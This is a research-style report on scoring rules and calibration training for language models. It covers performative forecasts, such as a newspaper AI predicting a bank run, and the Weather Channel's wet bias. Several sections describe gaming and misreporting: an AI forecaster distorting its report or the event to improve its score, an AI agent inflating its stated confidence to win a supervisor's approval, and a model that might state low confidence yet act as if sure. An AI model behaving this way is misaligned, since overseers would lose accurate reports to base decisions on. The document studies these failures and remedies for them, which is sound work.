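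A developer who already knows the right answers has little reason to use the sampled reward. Antunes and colleagues note that minimising the Brier score directly reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. Yuan's results support this. With full labels, this reward and three other methods that learn from one option at a time gave no better calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question than standard log-loss training followed by a single adjustment that made all the probabilities more or less extreme.

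The reward is more useful when the developer learns only whether the model's choice was right, as when an office sends a document to one department and finds out whether it belonged there. Even then, the developer can instead apply the Brier score directly to the chosen option's probability and let the gradient pass through it. Yuan did this with 5,000 simulated records of bank customers' queries, and the model was only 1.5 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the full labels.

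### Several answers at once

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis may want a list of possibilities instead of one answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to this case in March 2026. The model gives K different answers, each with its own confidence, and earns the number of right answers minus the average of their Brier scores. With K = 3, each answer that has a chance p of being right and an honest confidence adds

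p − p(1 − p)/3 = (2p + p²)/3

to the expected reward. This rises with p, so listing likelier answers always pays.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time and compared it with a model trained by ordinary RLCR, which they sampled three times. "Right answers" in the table is the average number per set of three, and the last two columns describe only the top answer.

| | Training | Right answers | Accuracy of top answer | Calibration error of top answer |
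|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | one answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| | three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | one answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| | three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming | one answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| | three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

The model with the new training produced more right answers on all three tasks, and it used fewer than half as many tokens because it reasoned once instead of three times. But its top answer was much less accurate on medical diagnosis. This may be partly because the reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it doesn't train the model to put the best one first.

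Calibration got worse on the HotpotQA questions. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make the confidences for its three answers add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. A well-calibrated model would have kept the total well below 100% on most questions and received a higher reward. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and training didn't stop the model from making its confidences add up to 100%.

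### What the experiments leave open

Calibrated confidences can stop being calibrated when someone uses them to choose between answers. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to judge whether other models' answers are right. Answers to which it gave a confidence of 80–90% were right 92% of the time. When they used it to pick the best of 32 answers, picks in the same confidence range were right only 78% of the time. Picking the highest of 32 scores favours answers that the model has overrated, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Zhuang and colleagues reduced such gaps to at most 2.7 percentage points by recalibrating the confidences with information about how the system selects answers.

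The tests of stated confidence used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Most of the answers were short ones that a program or another model could mark right or wrong. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work. They also warn that marking errors can carry over into the stated confidences, because the model learns to predict how the marker will judge an answer.

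It is also unclear how a model arrives at the confidence it states. Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict from the text of a response whether its answer was right. Small classifiers did better when the text included the RLCR model's analysis of its uncertainty, so the analysis contains useful information. The largest classifier, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well without it. These results don't show that the model bases its stated confidence on the analysis.

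These papers also do not test whether a model acts on the confidence it states. Every reward here scores the stated number after the model has answered, and nothing else depends on that number. A model could learn to state 30% accurately and still act as if it were sure when working as an agent. Researchers could check this by letting the model look up the answer for a small penalty and seeing whether it does so more often when it states a low confidence.

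## Forecasts that change the outcome or earn a second reward

Even a proper loss can stop rewarding honesty if the forecast affects the event or the forecaster wants something besides a low loss. For example, a newspaper's prediction of a bank run may cause readers to rush to withdraw their money, and an AI agent that states its confidence in a plan may also want permission to carry it out.

### A report that moves the event

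Suppose people trust a forecaster so much that an event becomes more likely when she says it is likely. If she reports a probability q, the chance of the event becomes

f(q) = 0.5 + 0.3q

so it is 50% if she reports 0% and 80% if she reports 100%. Only one report matches the chance it produces, which is 0.5/0.7, or about 71.4%. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a self-consistent forecast a fixed point. They use it as their standard of honesty, because it is what the forecaster herself believes once she has made the forecast. Researchers call the wider subject performative prediction.

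Her expected Brier score is

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)) = 0.4q² − 0.7q + 0.5

which is lowest at q = 0.875:

| Report | Resulting chance | Loss from misreporting | Loss from uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | 71.4% | 0 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 87.5% | 76.25% | 0.013 | 0.181 | 0.194 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

Unlike someone forecasting rain, this forecaster can reduce the uncertainty by pushing the chance of the event away from 50%, which lowers her loss by more than the misreporting raises it. Even claiming certainty scores better than the self-consistent forecast. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, since she improves her score by changing the world instead of by forecasting it better.

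### Why changing the proper loss doesn't help

If G is the convex curve behind a proper reward, a forecaster who reports q and so makes the chance f(q) has an expected reward of G(q) + (f(q) − q)G′(q). The slope of this with respect to her report is

f′(q)G′(q) + (f(q) − q)G″(q)

At a self-consistent forecast, the second term is zero. The first term is zero only if a small change in her report wouldn't move the chance, or if the forecast is at the bottom of the curve, which is 50% for both the Brier score and log loss. Otherwise she gains by moving away from the self-consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth influence f is drawn at random from a broad class, the best report has zero probability of being self-consistent, leaving aside reports of 0% and 100%.

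Setting the slope to zero also shows how far her best report is from the truth:

q − f(q) = f′(q) × G′(q)/G″(q)

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is f′(q) × (q − 0.5), which in the example is 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.1125. Log loss gives a smaller error here, since her best report is about 81% and the chance is then about 74%.

A forecaster may also have several self-consistent forecasts to choose from. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI reports a probability q that a bank will suffer a run, and the chance becomes

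f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. An honest report q has an expected score of G(q). Because G is convex, it is highest at one end of any range, so the honest forecast with the best expected score is always either the lowest or the highest. Under the Brier score, the expected losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to prefer 10%, where the bank is probably safe, to 90%, where a run is likely. If it may also misreport, its best strategy is to say that a run is certain. The chance of a run is then 94.6%, and the AI's expected loss falls to 0.054.

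### How large the errors can be

For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the resulting chance is at most half the slope of f, so with a slope of 0.3, the report can be off by up to 15 percentage points. It is off by the full 15 points when, for example, the self-consistent forecast is about 79%, because the forecaster then does best by reporting 100%, which makes the chance 85%. If f is a straight line with a slope above 0.5, the best report is always 0% or 100%, as it is under absolute error.

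Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes. They drew 1,000 random linear functions for how the forecast influences the probabilities and found the report with the best expected Brier score for 948 of them, abandoning the rest because the calculation took too long. The average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. In a quarter of cases, the distance was above 0.138. These are toy examples in which the forecast often has a strong influence, so they don't show how large the errors would be for real forecasts.

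### Losses designed for influential forecasts

For yes-or-no events, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a curve for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. If G′(q) = e^(Kq), the ratio is always 1/K. With K = 30 and a slope of at most 0.3, the report is never more than one percentage point from the truth.

But this loss penalises the same error about 150 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%, and about ten trillion times as heavily near 100% as near 0%. An AI trained on it might learn to forecast well only at the high end. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every loss with this kind of guarantee has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The designer must also know an upper limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome. And the loss still favours extreme self-consistent forecasts. With this curve, the newspaper's AI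 would prefer to forecast a 90% chance of a bank run, and with the mirror-image curve it would prefer to forecast 10%.

Even this remedy fails with three outcomes. For any limit on the influence, there is an amount of error that no proper loss can rule out, and when the influence is weak, that amount is at least proportional to its strength.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers an event that has a chance p before anyone forecasts it, and a forecast that then changes that chance. Under "drift", the chance moves towards the forecast, as when a prediction of inflation leads people to buy early and so raises prices. Under "reversion", an extreme forecast moves the chance towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. The paper adds audits, which may catch a forecaster who didn't report p, and are more likely to the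 further her report was from p.

The forecaster exaggerates under drift. Under reversion, she reports something closer to 50% than p, because an extreme forecast would make the event harder to predict. Chan proves that in both cases, whatever the penalty for failing an audit, no strictly proper score makes p the best report unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%. In the first example, which is a case of drift, an expected penalty of (q − p)² lowers the best report from 87.5% to 76%, and a penalty ten times as large lowers it to 72%. Larger penalties bring it closer to 71.4% but never all the way, because the penalty for a tiny misreport is negligible compared with the gain.

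Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and keeping the audits. The forecaster's report then affects only her chance of failing an audit, so she reports p. But the auditor needs a way to tell how far a report was from p, and a flat fee gives the forecaster little reason to work out p. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm for failing an audit.

Chan's idea of honesty also differs from self-consistency under reversion, though the two agree under drift. If p is 80%, reporting 80% reduces the chance to about 69%, so a forecaster who passes every audit publishes a number that is 11 points too high. People deciding what to do after reading the forecast would want the self-consistent number, about 73%, while someone studying how the election stood beforehand would want 80%.

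### Changing what the predictor optimises

Another approach keeps an ordinary proper loss but stops the predictor from taking its own influence into account. In repeated risk minimisation, the predictor makes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, and then chooses its next forecast as if that frequency were fixed. In the first example, a forecast of 50% makes the chance 65%, so the next forecast is 65%. That raises the chance to 69.5%, and the forecasts approach 71.4%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent, which takes small steps instead of jumping to the best forecast, also leads to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions.

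This assumes that training treats past outcomes as given, and that the forecasts influence outcomes weakly enough to settle. The starting point can also matter. In the bank example, a predictor that starts at 50% ends up at 10%, while one that starts at 65% ends up at 90%. Nothing steers the predictor towards the better result, or towards the worse one to improve its score.

A prediction market can also come close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader is too small to move the price much. Earlier proposals would have AI predictors forecast what would happen in a world the forecast can't influence. This removes the problem, but it requires a way to score a forecast that nobody has acted on, and the answer may be less useful to people who are about to act on it.

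Designers have more options when the forecast affects the world only by helping someone choose an action. One is to pick the action at random, giving every action some chance, and adjust the scores for those probabilities, but the decision-maker must then be willing to take an action the forecast advises against. Another is to base the score on the decision-maker's own goals, which the designer must know. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, also mention designs that score a proxy target or make forecasters compete in a zero-sum game.

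### A report that earns approval

Lovén and Tarkoma study the second failure, in which the report earns the forecaster a reward besides its score but doesn't change the event. Suppose an AI agent believes that an action it wants to take has a chance p of succeeding. It reports a confidence q and receives a Brier score once the result is known. A supervisor approves the action if q is at least 80%, and approval is worth 0.01 to the agent, in the same units as the Brier score.

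Reporting 80% instead of p adds (0.8 − p)² to the agent's expected Brier score. This is less than 0.01 if p is above 0.7, so every agent with a belief between 70% and 80% reports 80%. Agents outside that range report honestly, because those below it would lose too much by exaggerating and those above it get approval anyway. (Experts who want weight in an online algorithm also have a goal beyond a low loss, but there the algorithm can make the weight itself a proper score.)

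Suppose the supervisor gains 3 if an approved action succeeds, loses 7 if it fails, and gets nothing if she refuses it. She wants to approve an action exactly when its chance of success is above 70%. Approving every action, or none, would keep the reports honest but ignore the information in them.

A gentler rule would approve each action with a probability equal to the reported confidence. Every agent would then raise its report by half a percentage point, which the supervisor could subtract. But she would approve an agent with a 60% chance of success about 60% of the time, and refuse one with a 90% chance about 10% of the time. Any rule in which the probability of approval is an affine (straight-line) function of the report has this problem. To separate good actions from bad ones, approval has to go from never to always as the agent's belief crosses 70%, and a straight line is too gradual.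 Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the supervisor's best approval rule is therefore never affine, as long as approval isn't worth too much to the agent, and this best rule makes the agents misreport.

The supervisor can still make every decision correctly, because she can work out how far the agents will exaggerate. She only has to set the bar at 80% when she wants to approve beliefs above 70%. Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the reserve. It is the report at which exaggerating costs an agent on the borderline exactly what approval is worth. For the Brier score, the reserve is

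0.7 + √0.01 = 0.8

The reserve depends on the loss but not on how many agents are good or bad, so the supervisor doesn't need to know how many there are of each. Under log loss the reserve would be about 76%, and a supervisor who kept it at 80% would wrongly refuse agents with beliefs between 70% and about 74%.

The approval rule can also be gradual. The supervisor could refuse everyone who reports below 75%, approve everyone who reports above 80%, and let the probability of approval rise steadily in between. Agents whose true belief is just above 70% would still find it worth reporting 80%. Under the Brier score, this is the shallowest slope that sorts agents perfectly. If the slope is slightly shallower, the supervisor's loss grows only roughly as the cube of the shortfall in slope.

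If approval is worth more than 0.09, no bar works, because even an agent with a belief below 70% would report 100% to get it. The supervisor can instead approve a random fraction of the agents that report 100%. For example, if approval is worth 0.18, approving half of them makes the average reward 0.09. Only agents with a belief above 70% will then report 100%, but half of them will be refused. Under log loss, a high enough bar always works, because an agent that reports 100% without being certain has an infinite expected loss.

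### What the supervisor has to know

The method depends on knowing how much the agent values approval relative to its score. If the supervisor thinks approval is worth 0.01 but it is really worth 0.02, every agent with a belief above about 66% will get approval under a bar of 80%. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that this value comes from the agent's training, so a developer could lower it by giving accuracy more weight, but the supervisor may have only a rough estimate of it. The model also covers only a single decision with two outcomes. It scores every report, so someone has to find out how an action turns out even when the agent doesn't get approval to take it alone.

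The reports can be inaccurate even when the decisions are correct. Agents with beliefs of 71% and 79% both report 80%, so no later correction can recover their original beliefs. This matters only if the number is used after the supervisor's decision, for example when a doctor reads it as a patient's risk or an insurer uses it to set a premium. Checking the reports against results is slow because the number of results needed scales with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so detecting an exaggeration of five points takes about four times as many results as detecting one of ten.

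Charging the agent what approval is worth to it would solve this, because the agent would gain nothing from approval and have no reason to exaggerate. The supervisor's decisions would be no better than with the reserve, but the reports would be honest. Lovén and Tarkoma doubt that this would work for an AI agent that has no budget and whose rewards were fixed in training.

### The wet bias in consumer weather forecasts

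Weather forecasters on television and the internet may want satisfied viewers as well as accuracy. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 forecasts with the weather at 42 places in the United States between November 2004 and January 2006. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times. Its short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

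Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, made this "wet bias" famous in a 2012 book, *The Signal and the Noise*. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Silver calls the bias deliberate. According to Gizmodo's *Why Do We Force Weather Forecasters to Lie to Us*, the bias exists because people don't mind a day that turns out drier than forecast, but blame the forecaster if unexpected rain ruins a picnic.

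An extra penalty for unexpected rain could distort a forecast. Suppose a forecaster's loss is the Brier score plus a penalty of 0.45 if it rains after she reports a chance below 20%. If she believes the chance is 5%, reporting 20% adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to her expected Brier score and removes an expected penalty of 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225. For any belief between 5% and 20%, she does at least as well by reporting 20%. If her belief is 20% or higher, she still does best to report it, which roughly fits the pattern that Bickel and Kim found.

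Bickel and Kim suggest that the bias came from the forecasters' software, and they don't mention pleasing viewers. Forecasters at The Weather Channel didn't edit probabilities directly. They changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the underlying numbers as little as possible to fit the new words. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated all such chances as nearly the same. This might also explain why the channel forecast 10% only half as often as 20%.

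The best evidence for a deliberate bias is a remark by Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at The Weather Channel who also explained its procedures to Bickel and Kim. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Wet Bias* (2014), Rose told Silver that if the forecast "has zero bias in precipitation, we are in trouble". The remark supports a motive but doesn't show how much of the bias that motive caused. Both explanations predict too many 20% forecasts and too few 10% forecasts, so the data can't distinguish between them, and both may be partly right. Some of the same-day gap may also come from Bickel and Kim's method. They didn't count rain that fell before they collected the forecast, so in some time zones they measured less than the full 12 hours the forecast was meant to cover.

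Some later accounts go beyond the evidence. Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite Bickel and Kim for the claim that viewers dislike surprise rain, and give the example of a 5% chance reported as 25%, but neither the claim nor the example appears in Bickel and Kim's paper.

The bias was also much less consistent in a larger study. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 13 million forecasts from three providers for 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts in the two studies compare as follows:

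| | Average forecast chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|
| October–March, 2004–06 | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| October–March, 2008–10 | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| April–September, 2004–06 | 26.2% | 19.8% |
| April–September, 2008–10 | 22.5% | 21.8% |

The summer bias had nearly disappeared, while the smaller winter bias had grown. Forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too dry in both seasons. In Bickel and colleagues' figures for the Southeast, which combine next-day and longer-range forecasts, it rained 17% of the time after a forecast of 20%. The corresponding figure for the West was 16%.

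The larger study also complicates the comparison with the government's National Weather Service. According to ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019), Eric Floehr, who co-wrote that study, told Silver that commercial forecasts regularly overstated the chance of rain and that the government's were more accurate. But in the study, the government's forecasts understated the chance of rain by about three percentage points in winter and four and a half in summer. Part of that gap probably arose because the Weather Service's website generally didn't show chances of 10% or less, and Bickel and colleagues counted a missing number as 0%. They also left out same-day forecasts, so their study can't confirm or refute the 5.5% figure.
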